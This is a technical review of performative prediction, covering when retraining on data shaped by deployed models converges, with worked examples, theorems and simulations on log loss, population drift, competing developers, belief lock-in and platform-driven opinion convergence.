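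Log loss is not convex in a neural network's weights. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the correct token's score relative to the other is the product of two weights, s = ab. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a score of 1 and a loss of 0.31. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the score is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the loss were convex, it could not be higher at the halfway point than the average of the losses at the two ends. Large networks have many such pairs of settings, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, while averaging the weights from before and after the swap makes the two units identical.

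Retraining on log loss can still converge. For a single forecast, log loss and squared error have the same best fit, R(p), so retraining produces the same sequence of forecasts under both. With R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, that sequence converges to 40%. The classical theorem predicts this for squared error, but it doesn't apply to log loss as a function of scores, where γ is zero.

### Moving the conditions from weights to predictions

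Mofakhami and colleagues gave the first convergence theorem that allows a loss to be non-convex in the weights. Retraining converges to a unique set of stable predictions if

√(Cε) · M/γ < 1.

Here γ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the predictions, and M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction. The sensitivity ε, as described earlier, relates the distance between two models' predictions to the χ² divergence between their data. The constant C, which is at least 1, is included because two models' predictions may be closer together on the data that some deployment produces than on the original data.

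The theorem also requires the set of available models to be convex, so that the average of any two models' predictions is itself available. The set of networks of a fixed size is generally not convex, since averaging the outputs of two networks usually takes a network twice as wide. A second version of the theorem covers such networks under squared error. It requires 2√(Cε) · M/γ to be below 1, and it guarantees only that the models end up near a stable one. The distance depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictions.

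A counterexample shows why the theorem needs the χ² divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the best prediction is always 3.75. The model predicts ax/ε for an input x, where the developer chooses a between 1 and 3, and deploying the model moves every input to x = εa. If she deploys a = 1.5, the next best fit must satisfy 1.5a = 3.75, which gives a = 2.5. After she deploys that, the best fit is 1.5 again, so retraining alternates between the two values. Making ε smaller reduces how far the inputs move, but it makes the model steeper in the same proportion, so the predictions change just as much. Neural networks can be very steep in their inputs, and in that case limiting how far the inputs move is not enough to make retraining converge. A limit on the χ² divergence rules this case out because the divergence is infinite between data that sit at two different points.

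Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theorem on records of loan applicants, using a rule they wrote themselves for how applicants respond. A network gives each applicant a default score f between 0 and 1 − δ. With probability f + δ, the applicant replaces the features that are easy to change, such as the number of credit lines, with those of another applicant chosen at random. For squared error, √(Cε) · M/γ equals (1 − δ)/δ.

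| δ | (1 − δ)/δ, convex set of models | Twice that, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 18 |

A network with six hidden units behaved as the theorem predicts at δ = 0.9 and 0.7. The results at 0.4 and 0.1 don't test the theorem, because it makes no prediction there. At δ = 0.9, at least 90% of applicants change their features regardless of the model's predictions, so the choice of model can alter an applicant's chance of changing them by at most ten percentage points.

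*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) removes the constant C by measuring the distance between two models on the data that one of them produces. Retraining then converges if √ε · M/γ is below 1. The paper also proves that this condition is tight, meaning that for any larger value there is a problem on which retraining fails.

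Fitting each new model to a mixture of datasets from earlier deployments can raise that limit. Averaging the last two datasets raises it from 1 to about 1.155, provided C is close to 1. In a credit simulation, averaging two datasets nearly halved the change in loss that each early deployment caused, and averaging more datasets brought smaller additional gains.

In the worked example with a shifting mean, averaging over datasets can stop retraining from diverging when predictions are self-defeating, but not when they are self-reinforcing. If the mean is 1 − 1.2θ, ordinary retraining diverges, but fitting to the last two datasets shrinks the error by about 23% per round. If the mean is 1 + 1.2θ, averaging only slows the error's growth from 20% per round to 13%. Training sets for language models already mix text from several eras, which may unintentionally dampen the feedback from self-defeating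 predictions somewhat.

### Whether a language model meets these conditions

Log loss has trouble meeting the conditions on γ and M together.

| Loss | As a function of | γ above zero? | M finite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Log loss | Scores | No | Yes |
| Log loss | Probability of one of two tokens | Yes | No |
| Log loss | Probabilities of three or more tokens | No | No |

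The gradient of log loss with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other token, so its length is at most √2. The gradient with respect to the probabilities grows without limit as the probability of the actual token approaches zero. With three or more tokens, the loss is also flat in some directions in probability space, because shifting probability between two tokens that did not occur leaves it unchanged.

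Capping the scores makes γ positive. If two tokens' scores differ by at most 5, their probabilities stay between 0.7% and 99.3%. Then γ is 0.0066, M is 0.993, and Cε must be below 0.000045. A real vocabulary would need a much looser cap, since most tokens are far less likely than 0.7% at any given position. γ shrinks exponentially as the cap loosens.

Both theorems also assume that the developer finds the exact best fit in every round. Li and Wai (2024) point out in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* that for a neural network this means solving a non-convex problem exactly each time. Small errors can still leave the models close to the stable one. Suppose an exact fit would multiply the distance to the stable predictions by q, and each actual fit misses the best predictions by at most η. The models then end up within about η/(1 − q) of the stable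 one, which is 2η for q = 0.5 and 10η for q = 0.9. But the developer of a language model cannot tell how large η is, because she does not know the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach on her text.

### Settling for a stationary model

Li and Wai drop the assumptions that the developer fits each model exactly and that the loss is convex, but they guarantee a weaker kind of stability. The developer trains the model by stochastic gradient descent on samples from the data that the current model produces. This leads to approximately stationary models, for which the gradient of the loss on their own data is close to zero. A small change to the weights would barely lower this loss, though a large one might lower it a lot.

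A stationary point can be a poor model, as the example s = ab shows. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero for any data, because each weight's gradient is a multiple of the other weight. The model there always predicts 50%, and it is stationary even if the event happens 90% of the time. Noise usually pushes gradient descent away from such points, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

The theorem's guarantee weakens gradually as people respond more strongly, with no threshold like ρ < 1. For small ε, the expected squared gradient falls below a bound proportional to ε. The bound is proportional to ε² if the developer computes exact gradients, and it approaches that scaling if she makes many updates between deployments. For large ε, the bound is too high to be informative. The bound also applies to a model drawn at random from all those the procedure produces, so it doesn't show that the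 models stop changing.

Li and Wai need no threshold because they require the loss either to be bounded or to change at a limited rate as the data points move. Log loss is unbounded, but capping the scores causes much less trouble here than it did in prediction space. With 50,000 tokens and scores between −10 and 10, the loss never exceeds 31, and the maximum grows only linearly with the cap. The more serious difficulty is that ε is again a rate per unit of distance between weights, which has no finite value for a network unless the developer also limits the size of the weights.

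Li and Wai trained a network with 3,421 parameters to detect spam in a set of 4,601 emails, using log loss with a small penalty on the weights. Simulated senders adjusted each email's features to lower its spam score. The gradient fell close to zero. The strength of the senders' response made little difference, although the theorem allows larger gradients for stronger responses. Li and Wai suspect that their model of the senders explains this. In a separate test with a linear classifier, stronger responses did lead to larger gradients.

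### Adding a penalty until ρ is below 1

A developer can also create curvature by adding a penalty to the loss. In the example that alternates between −1 and 1, adding a penalty of (λ/2)θ² means that each round of retraining replaces θ with −(βε/λ)θ. Once λ exceeds βε, the models converge to 0, which was also the stable model without the penalty. Perdomo and colleagues suggest this remedy for losses that are convex but not strongly convex.

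*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) builds a classifier with a penalty on large parameters. The classifier uses a kernel, a fixed formula for the similarity between data points, so the boundaries between classes can be curved while the loss stays convex in the trained parameters θ. The loss is the penalty, ½|θ|², plus w times the average error, where the developer chooses w. The curvature of the loss is at least 1 for any w. Retraining converges if εw is below 1, where ε measures how much a prediction error changes between two deployments' data, per unit of distance between the deployed models.

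Choosing w gives the developer less control than it seems to. She has to measure ε again after lowering w, because the definition of ε involves the retrained models, which depend on w. A small w also reduces the weight that training gives to the classifier's errors.

Anagnostides and colleagues object that increasing regularisation until ρ is below 1 can eliminate the meaningful stable points. For example, the S-shaped response with k = 8 has stable forecasts of 2.1%, 50% and 97.9%, each of which is accurate once announced. Suppose the forecaster adds 1.5(p − 0.3)² to the squared error, which pulls her forecasts towards 30%. This lowers ρ from 2 to 0.8. The three accurate forecasts are no longer stable, and retraining converges from any start to 21.8%. When she announces that forecast, the event happens only 9.5% of the time.

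A penalty on the distance from the previous model avoids this defect because it vanishes once the model stops changing. It works like taking smaller steps, so it can stop forecasts from alternating but not from drifting ever further in one direction. Khorsandi and colleagues derived a convergence rate for this variant and found no improvement over ordinary retraining.

The usual penalty on a network's squared weights cannot make the loss strongly convex without ruining the model. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum. Swapping two hidden units in a layer changes neither the outputs nor the penalty, so it must leave that minimum unchanged, which requires the two units to have identical weights. At the minimum, all the units in any fully connected hidden layer would therefore be identical. In the example s = ab, a penalty of ½(a² + b²) makes the loss convex, but it also puts the minimum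 at (0, 0) for any data, so the model always predicts 50%.

### Training a small module on a frozen model

A developer who trains only part of a network needs the loss to be strongly convex only in the weights she trains. If she freezes everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores, the scores are linear in the trained weights. Log loss is then convex in those weights, and adding a penalty of (λ/2)|θ|² makes it strongly convex. Hidden units can't be exchanged when the earlier layers are frozen, so the penalty need not ruin the model. Distance between weights also becomes a reasonable measure of how much two models differ, because if the features have length at most 1, a small change in the weights cannot change the scores much.

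If there are two possible outcomes and the response affects only the outcomes, β is then at most 1 and ρ is at most ε/λ, so the classical theorem applies if the penalty λ exceeds the sensitivity ε. A strong response therefore still calls for a strong penalty, which may again distort the predictions.

Not every small module restores convexity. Low-rank adapters, a common tool for fine-tuning language models, multiply two small trained matrices, so they lose convexity in the same way as s = ab. The guarantee also holds only while the frozen part stays the same. If the next release uses a new network with different features, retraining starts over on a different problem.

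Freezing and the theorems above do not help with training on user ratings either, because they all apply to fitting a supervised loss to data that stay fixed during the fit. If the loss is the negative of the rating, it does not depend on the model when the log is fixed, so it has no curvature. If the developer adds a penalty for departing from a reference model, the best fit is the reference model. If she instead weights the log loss of each reply by its rating, every negative rating turns a convex term into a concave one.

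Demirel, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity*, added a small module to frozen image and text classifiers, but with a different aim. Their module predicts how a deployment will change the data, so that the developer can correct the classifier in advance. In their simulations, classes that the classifier had identified accurately became rarer in the next round, as they might if testers kept looking for examples that it got wrong. The module predicted the next round's class proportions from the classifier's accuracy on each class, and reweighted the classifier's outputs to match.

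Over 200 rounds with the strongest simulated response, the adapter raised average accuracy over an unadjusted classifier's by 3.31 and 4.25 percentage points on two image datasets, and by 2.83 and 1.3 points on two text datasets. Correcting with the true class proportions would have raised it by 9.4 and 6.88 points on the image datasets. Fine-tuning the whole network after every round did worse than leaving it unchanged, because it fitted the network to class proportions that the next response changed.

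The adapter also helped to choose between models before deployment. The classifier that was initially the most accurate of three became the least accurate after deployment, falling from 82.6% to 72.5%, and the adapter correctly predicted how all three would rank. It still worked when Demirel and colleagues replaced the frozen image network with larger ones.

The adapter is itself a neural network, so its loss is not convex in its weights, and the evidence that it works comes from experiments. The researchers also gave it the numbers that drive the response, which are the accuracies on each class. To use the method for a chatbot, a developer would first have to find a similarly short summary of what people react to.

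## When people's response changes over time

The convergence theorem applies one map over and over, so the distribution map D must not change between rounds, which is a strong assumption about people. Suppose a developer releases version A of an assistant, replaces it with version B, and later brings A back. Under a fixed map, the second release of A produces data with the same distribution as the first, whatever users learned, wrote or came to expect while B was in use. If A instead stayed in use for a year, the distribution would not change after the first round.

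Measured responses can change even when the AI stays the same. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the gap in engagement ratings between warm and cold versions of the AI shrank by more than half, although each participant kept the same version throughout.

People may learn how far to trust a system. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) models a group that faces a shared risk and receives forecasts of its own behaviour. Members decide whether to trust a forecast by how accurate earlier ones were, so the same forecast has a different effect after a series of accurate forecasts than after a series of inaccurate ones. The model is theoretical and does not show how quickly real users gain or lose trust. Changes in belief also persist, since part of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured remained a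 month later. A successor released within that month would therefore be used by people whose views the old version had already changed.

Text lasts longer than opinions, and model output that enters later training sets can cause model collapse, which *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes as the degradation of a model trained on model-generated data. Other developers' systems also affect the same people. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of several navigation apps that forecast travel times on the same roads, where the actual times depend on all the apps' forecasts. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to any model. Lee and Zrnic mention the seasons, new policies and market forces.

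### Responses that build up over several rounds

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, Tr, which gives the next data distribution from the present one and the newly deployed model:

d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t)).

In one of their examples, the population moves only part of the way towards its full response in each round:

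d(t) = (1 − δ) d(t−1) + δ D(θ(t)).

With δ = 0.1, a tenth of the new data follow the response to the current model and nine tenths follow the previous round's distribution. An old model's influence shrinks by a tenth each round but never reaches zero. Setting δ = 1 recovers the original framework.

Their convergence condition covers any transition map, not just this one. It redefines ε as a joint sensitivity: if the present data change by a distance w and the model by a distance m, the next data may change by at most ε(w + m). Retraining then converges to a unique stable pair, a model and a distribution that reproduce each other, if

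ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

When β and γ are equal, ε must be below 1/2, whereas the original theorem only required it to be below 1. In the paper's example, the outcome y moves to 1 + εy + εθ in each round. The developer scores a guess θ by its squared error, so she always sets θ to the last outcome, and the new outcome is 1 + 2εy. With ε = 0.6, each change is 1.2 times the one before, so retraining diverges even though ε is below 1.

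The problem is easier to see if the developer stops retraining and holds θ fixed. With ε = 0.6, the outcome keeps moving until it settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ. Each unit of change in θ therefore moves the outcome by 0.6 in the first round but by 1.5 eventually. In general, the long-run sensitivity can be as large as ε/(1 − ε). Brown and colleagues' condition is the classical condition ρ < 1 with this long-run figure in place of ε. The same substitution gives their bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, where "optimal" now means having the lowest loss after the population has settled.

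In this example, a company that compared two versions of an assistant over a single round would measure a sensitivity of 0.6 and conclude that retraining was safe. To find the sensitivity of 1.5, it would have to run a longer comparison in which each group kept its version. A short comparison can also overstate the later effect, as in the engagement ratings, where the difference was larger in the first session than it was later.

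The general condition is stricter than necessary for the map that moves part of the way. In each round, the share 1 − δ of the data carries over the old error in full, and the share δ carries at most ρ times that error, where ρ is the ordinary feedback strength of D. The new error is at most 1 − δ(1 − ρ) times the old one, so retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1, however slowly people respond. Convergence does take longer when they respond slowly. With ρ = 0.5, bringing the error below 1% of its initial size takes 7 rounds if people respond at once and 90 if δ is 0.1.

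When predictions are self-defeating, people's inertia can make retraining converge where it otherwise wouldn't, just as smaller steps by the developer can. For example, if people's full response would bring the mean of the data to 1 − 1.2θ, the error grows each round when they respond fully, but shrinks to a tenth of its size each round when they move only halfway towards that mean.

A developer could also wait for the population to settle before retraining. Brown and colleagues simulated this with three groups of loan applicants. One group reacted to the current credit model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Waiting three rounds between retrainings took more time overall, but required fewer retrainings when applicants responded weakly or moderately. The group that reacted quickest had an early advantage, receiving 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest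 over the first ten rounds when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. The researchers specified how the applicants would react, as in the 2020 simulation they adapted.

The transition map is fixed, and its only inputs are the current data and the new model. Users' trust would often violate this assumption. Two groups might write identical prompts this month but respond differently to the same update because one has recently received a run of bad advice. A modeller can fix this by including trust in each user's data, but only if it can be measured. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), by Saig and Rosenfeld, avoids the problem by assuming a simple state, in which the population is a mixture of groups whose own data never change and whose sizes shift according to how accurate the predictor is for each. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify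 that a fixed transition map exists in practice, or to measure its sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo drop the map and let the data depend on the whole history of deployments, but the stability they obtain is weaker.

Once the population has a state, a developer may also have reason to plan ahead. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the problem becomes a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, where the population's data is the state and the choice of model is the action. They argue that methods designed for this problem can still do better than general reinforcement learning, because the developer sees samples of the current data in every round.

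### Chasing a moving target

Outside change can be added to the linear example, in which the data have mean μ + εθ and each round of retraining sets the model to the last observed mean. Let μ now rise by v every round. The stable model, μ/(1 − ε), then rises by v/(1 − ε) per round. Retraining multiplies the old gap by ε, but meanwhile the target moves on, so

new gap = ε × old gap + v/(1 − ε).

The gap stops changing when it equals v/(1 − ε)², which is 4v at ε = 0.5 and 100v at ε = 0.9. If people did not respond to the model, the gap would still be v, because the model would be one round out of date. The table starts from a stable model, with ε = 0.5 and v = 0.1.

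| Round | μ | Stable model | Deployed model | Gap | Error on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.100 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.250 | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.425 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| Limit | – | – | – | 0.400 | 0.200 |

The last column shows how far the deployed model's guess falls short of the mean of the data it produces. This shortfall approaches v/(1 − ε), which is 2v at ε = 0.5 and 10v at ε = 0.9. It is smaller than the gap to the stable model because the data follow the deployed model only part of the way, so they never get as far ahead of it as the stable model does. A developer who sees the same shortfall every round can add it to each later fit, which closes the gap without her knowing v or ε, but this works only while the drift is steady. Retraining twice as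 often is a more general remedy because it halves v, the drift per round, as long as people still have time to respond between releases.

Lee and Zrnic's *Partially Performative Prediction*, from June 2026, deals with drift of any shape. In round t, the data come from the mixture

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is an outside distribution that the model does not affect and α_t is its share. Outside data weaken the feedback from ρ to (1 − α)ρ, as described earlier, and the time-varying theory adds a guarantee for a stable model that keeps moving. Let q be (1 − α)ρ for the smallest outside share in any round, and let K be the most that the performative risk changes per unit of change in the model. If q is below 1, the developer's total excess loss over T rounds, compared with the stable model of each round, is at most

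K/(1 − q) × (initial distance from the stable model + total distance the stable model travels).

If the stable model eventually stops moving, the total excess stays bounded and the average excess falls to zero. If it moves at a constant pace forever, the bound grows with every round and allows a permanent excess, like the constant error in the linear example. The guarantee only limits the excess over the stable model's risk, which may itself be high.

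Increasing the share of training data that comes from outside, α, makes the target move faster but weakens the feedback. Suppose ε is 1.5, so that retraining would diverge without outside data, and the mean of the outside source rises by w per round. Then v is αw, and the sensitivity of the mixture is (1 − α)ε. If 40% of the data come from outside, the model ends up 40w behind the stable point. If 80% do, it ends up only about 1.6w behind, even though v is twice as large.

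Lee and Zrnic ran simulations based on credit records of 30,000 people. When the outside source changed at random every round, retraining did best if the share of outside data fell quickly, but with a fixed source it did best using only outside data. Outside data can also help a developer minimize performative risk, because under Miller and colleagues' regularity condition the risk is convex when (1 − α)ρ is at most one half, where α is the outside share. With ρ = 0.75, an outside share of 40% is enough.

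This framework still holds D fixed. It also treats the shares α_t as given, although a more popular language model would presumably influence a larger share of text. And it has no category for text by someone who picked up an idea from last year's model, since that text is neither a response to the current model nor from an outside source.

### Several developers at once

A developer might count text influenced by her competitors' models as outside data. This works only if the competitors don't react to her, but they do if they retrain on web text that her model has influenced.

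Narang and colleagues let each developer's data depend on everybody's models. For developer i, ε_i is the most that her data can move per unit of joint change in all the models, and ρ_i is ε_iβ_i/γ_i. If each developer's loss depends only on her own model and the data, and all of them retrain in every round, the models converge to a unique stable combination when

√(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ²) < 1.

Three developers, each with ρ = 0.5, meet this condition with a total of 0.87. Four have a total of exactly 1, which is too high, and five have a total of about 1.12. A hundred developers with equal ρ would each need a ρ below 0.1.

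The linear example shows how this can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose five developers all guess the same quantity, whose mean is μ + 0.224 × (the sum of their guesses). A developer who changes only her own model sees the mean move by 0.224 for each unit she changes her guess, which looks safe. But if all five start from the same guess and retrain together, each round multiplies the error by 5 × 0.224, or 1.12, so the error keeps growing. In the theorem, ρ is 0.5 for each developer, because a joint change can move the data further than any single change of the same size.

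Adding developers does not always increase feedback. If people respond to the average of the five guesses, each company's influence is diluted and the multiplier is the same as for a single company. If each company has its own separate public, five loops with ρ = 0.5 each converge independently, even though the condition combines them into 1.12 and so is not met. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. To determine whether the loops converge when it fails, the companies need to know how their influences combine, which none of them can learn by testing only its own product.

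Narang and colleagues assume that the joint response stays fixed over time, and in their retraining procedure all the developers update their models at the same time. They also consider developers who account for how their own models affect the data. These developers would settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can lower her loss by changing only her own model, but finding one efficiently requires stronger assumptions.

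### Lock-in among the users of one model

The theory so far concerns whether the models settle. A population might settle on a false belief, and Qiu and colleagues propose that feedback between language models and their users will cause this. They use the term "lock-in" for a belief becoming dominant and then persisting despite contrary evidence.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. A belief about that number consists of an estimate and a degree of confidence. Users collect their own noisy measurements. In every round, the AI system combines the users' beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each user adds the broadcast to their own evidence. The system discounts the users' stated confidence by a factor λ₁, and the users discount the system's by a factor λ₂.

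The trouble comes from double counting. Users treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs and everyone else's. Each full loop multiplies this recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is at most 1, the group's estimates converge to the truth. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value that reflects its early measurement errors. With 100 users, this happens if λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed about 0.1.

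λ₁ and λ₂ may change as the group grows, so that threshold may be harder to cross with millions of users than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends. The result also depends on users never realising that the system learned from them. If they discounted what they had contributed, they would not treat their own beliefs as new evidence when the system repeated them.

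The team then ran the simulation with a language model instead of equations. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and also an authority that read all their opinions, summarised them and reported back. The four topics included whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. On every topic, opinions became less diverse and ended near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg runs, the average moved from near the middle to about 0.9.

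These simulations show that such a loop can produce convergence, but they provide little evidence about whether people would behave this way. The simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence from the world. They also ran on the same model as the authority, so the model's biases may explain part of the agreement. The authority received the opinions in its prompt, and no model was trained between rounds.

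Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party site over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

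Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers then checked whether the trend changed suddenly on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Slow changes in who uses the site or what they ask about should not cause a sudden change on those dates. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. For one of the switches, other measures of diversity gave unclear results, and one of them pointed upwards. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for user identity, found lower diversity after updates on all six measures. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

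Even a clean kink would support only half of the hypothesis, namely that the data depend on the model, which is ordinary performativity. It would not show that the model passed users' own opinions back to them. A new version has learned from newer human data, but its abilities, style and refusals have changed too, and any of these changes could affect what people type. The study doesn't measure beliefs directly either, because people whose prompts cover a narrower range of concepts can still hold any range of opinions. Qiu and colleagues write that they have not ruled out all other explanations and are not certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own users and outsiders could run with a browser extension.

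### When a platform predicts opinions

A population can also lose its diversity while every model in the loop is accurate. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, study a platform that predicts people's opinions and shows them content to match. Each round has three steps. People start from a mixture of their innate opinion and the platform's prediction for them:

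starting opinion = (1 − s) × innate opinion + s × prediction,

where s is their susceptibility to the platform. They then talk to their friends and move towards their friends' average, while staying partly anchored to their starting opinion. Finally, the platform observes the resulting opinions and uses them as its next predictions.

Suppose two friends have innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8. They talk once in every round, and each moves a fifth of the way towards the other, which shrinks the gap to 60% of its size. Without a platform, each round starts again from the innate opinions, so the friends end every round at 0.32 and 0.68. With a platform, some of the narrowing from each round carries over to the next through the prediction.

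| Susceptibility s | Stable opinions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 and 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 and 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 and 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues prove that this holds much more widely. If everyone has the same number of friends and the same susceptibilities, the average opinion stays the same and the variance falls as s rises. As s approaches 1, any connected network reaches consensus, provided people are open to their friends' opinions but do not follow them completely. In the classical model, which includes friends but no platform, such people keep disagreeing.

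In this model, people's opinions in each round depend only on their innate opinions and the current predictions, so the distribution map is fixed, and for the two friends the feedback strength is s. For any s below 1, the convergence theorem guarantees that the models will settle under retraining. But earlier rounds still affect people through the platform's predictions, so their opinions can undergo a large and lasting change even though the models settle.

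People can also influence strangers through the platform's predictions. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who looks at five products and buys a laptop. The platform then recommends that laptop to a stranger who looks at the same five products. In the paper's model, when a platform cannot observe some people, its prediction for them is the average opinion of those it can observe. Because the platform shows them this prediction, even a person who ignores all their friends is influenced by strangers.

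Such spillovers make influence harder to measure. If the platform pushes one person towards a chosen opinion, the effect reaches even people who pay no attention to the platform, and it grows with the susceptibility of the people around them, because retraining feeds the changed opinions back into the platform's model. Wu and colleagues conclude that standard causal designs may underestimate a platform's performative power. A short experiment with a control group would miss the later rounds of retraining, and the control group's opinions would also have shifted.

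Their simulation used 2,163 members of the Slovak social network Pokec, with opinions inferred from what they had written about smoking. After 30 rounds of retraining, almost all the variance in opinions had disappeared, even when the platform used a regression or a small neural network instead of perfect predictions. The friendships and starting opinions were real, but the researchers chose the rules of influence. They set susceptibility to the platform at about 0.9 on average, so people moved nine tenths of the way from their own opinion to the prediction. In the persuasion experiments, a conversation moved opinion by about 14 points out of 100, which is far less than nine tenths of the way for anyone who doesn't already nearly agree. The simulation is therefore no evidence that any real platform has made opinions more alike.

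The earlier paper *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. In its model, a weak platform tends to allow consensus, while a strong one makes lasting disagreement likely and polarisation high. The platform's effect on the two friends is also easy to reverse. If the platform exaggerates by showing each friend content twice as far from the middle as their last opinion, the stable gap at s = 0.5 is 0.45, compared with 0.36 without a platform and 0.26 with accurate predictions.

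## Stability guarantees that make no assumption about how people respond

The classical convergence theorem can fail if people respond strongly, if their response jumps, or if it depends on earlier models. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo prove a guarantee that covers all three cases, because it assumes nothing about the distribution map. But the stability it guarantees is weaker, since the developer chooses at random among several models. They allow this because a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally hard to find.

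Suppose a developer has deployed the models θ₁, …, θ_T and now draws one of them at random for each new deployment. This mixture is stable within a tolerance τ if, on the data the mixture produces, no single model has an average loss more than τ below the mixture's own.

Farina and Perdomo obtain such mixtures from no-regret algorithms, which choose a model in each round and then see new data. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. In a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round falls to zero even if an adversary picks the data after seeing the model. A public that reacts to the model, in whatever way, is a special case of such an adversary. They prove that if a developer runs any no-regret algorithm for T rounds and mixes the resulting models equally, the mixture is stable within Regret_T/T, the average regret.

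### The proof

Take any rival model θ*. For each round t, let a_t be the expected loss of θ_t minus that of θ*, both on data from D(θ_t). The mixture's disadvantage against the rival is the average of the a_t. The developer can't observe a_t, but she does observe b_t, the same difference on the data point z_t that she drew from D(θ_t). So

average of a_t = average of b_t + average of (a_t − b_t).

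The average of b_t is at most Regret_T/T, because the rival cannot have a lower total loss on the observed data than the best model in hindsight.

The other average is zero in expectation. The algorithm fixes θ_t before z_t arrives, so given everything that happened earlier, the expected value of b_t is exactly a_t. Each difference a_t − b_t is like the payoff of a fair bet. A gambler may choose her stakes by looking at earlier results, but her expected winnings are still zero. (A running total of this kind is called a martingale.)

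The proof never compares D(θ) with D(φ), so the result holds without a limit on the sensitivity ε. Convexity matters only because the developer needs a no-regret algorithm for her loss.

The guarantee in expectation applies to any rival chosen before the run. For rivals chosen after the run, Farina and Perdomo prove a bound that holds with high probability, but it has an extra term that shrinks roughly as √(d/T), where d is the number of parameters and T is the number of deployments. If the parameters far outnumber the deployments, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

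### The step function again

In the step-function example, the outcome is 1 if the guess is at most one half and 0 if it is higher, so no single guess is stable. Suppose the developer fits each guess to all past outcomes instead of only the latest. Under squared error, she then guesses their average. Starting from 0, her guesses are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571 and so on. From the third guess on, every second guess is exactly one half, and the guesses in between fall towards one half.

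A guess of one half is not stable by itself, because the outcome is then always 1. But the mixture also contains guesses slightly above one half, after which the outcome is 0. Its data are therefore half ones and half zeros, for which the best single guess is one half. No alternative could improve on the mixture by more than 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 or 0.003 after 1,000. In the limit, the mixture also has the lowest possible performative risk, which stable mixtures often do not.

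Farina and Perdomo defend randomisation with the example of Wisconsin's schools, where each pupil would respond to the score they received rather than the mixture it came from. Users of a language model talk to each other, so when the public uses many versions at once, the outcome may not be the average of what each version would have produced alone. The theorem would then apply only to the sequence of past deployments, in which one version followed another.

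### How many deployments it takes

Farina and Perdomo get their rates by inserting known regret bounds into the theorem. In the table, G is the largest gradient of the loss, D without brackets is the largest distance between two permitted models, and α measures how sharply the loss curves along its own gradient.

| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on a rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent | 3GD/(2√T) |
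| Strongly convex | Gradient descent, or refitting to all past data | G²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
| Squared or log loss of a linear model | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | 2(1/α + GD) · d · log(T)/T |

The classical theorem does not cover the losses in the last row unless the developer adds a penalty, because they are not strongly convex for every data point. In the strongly convex case, the rate matches earlier results for ρ below 1 up to a logarithmic factor, but it holds however people respond.

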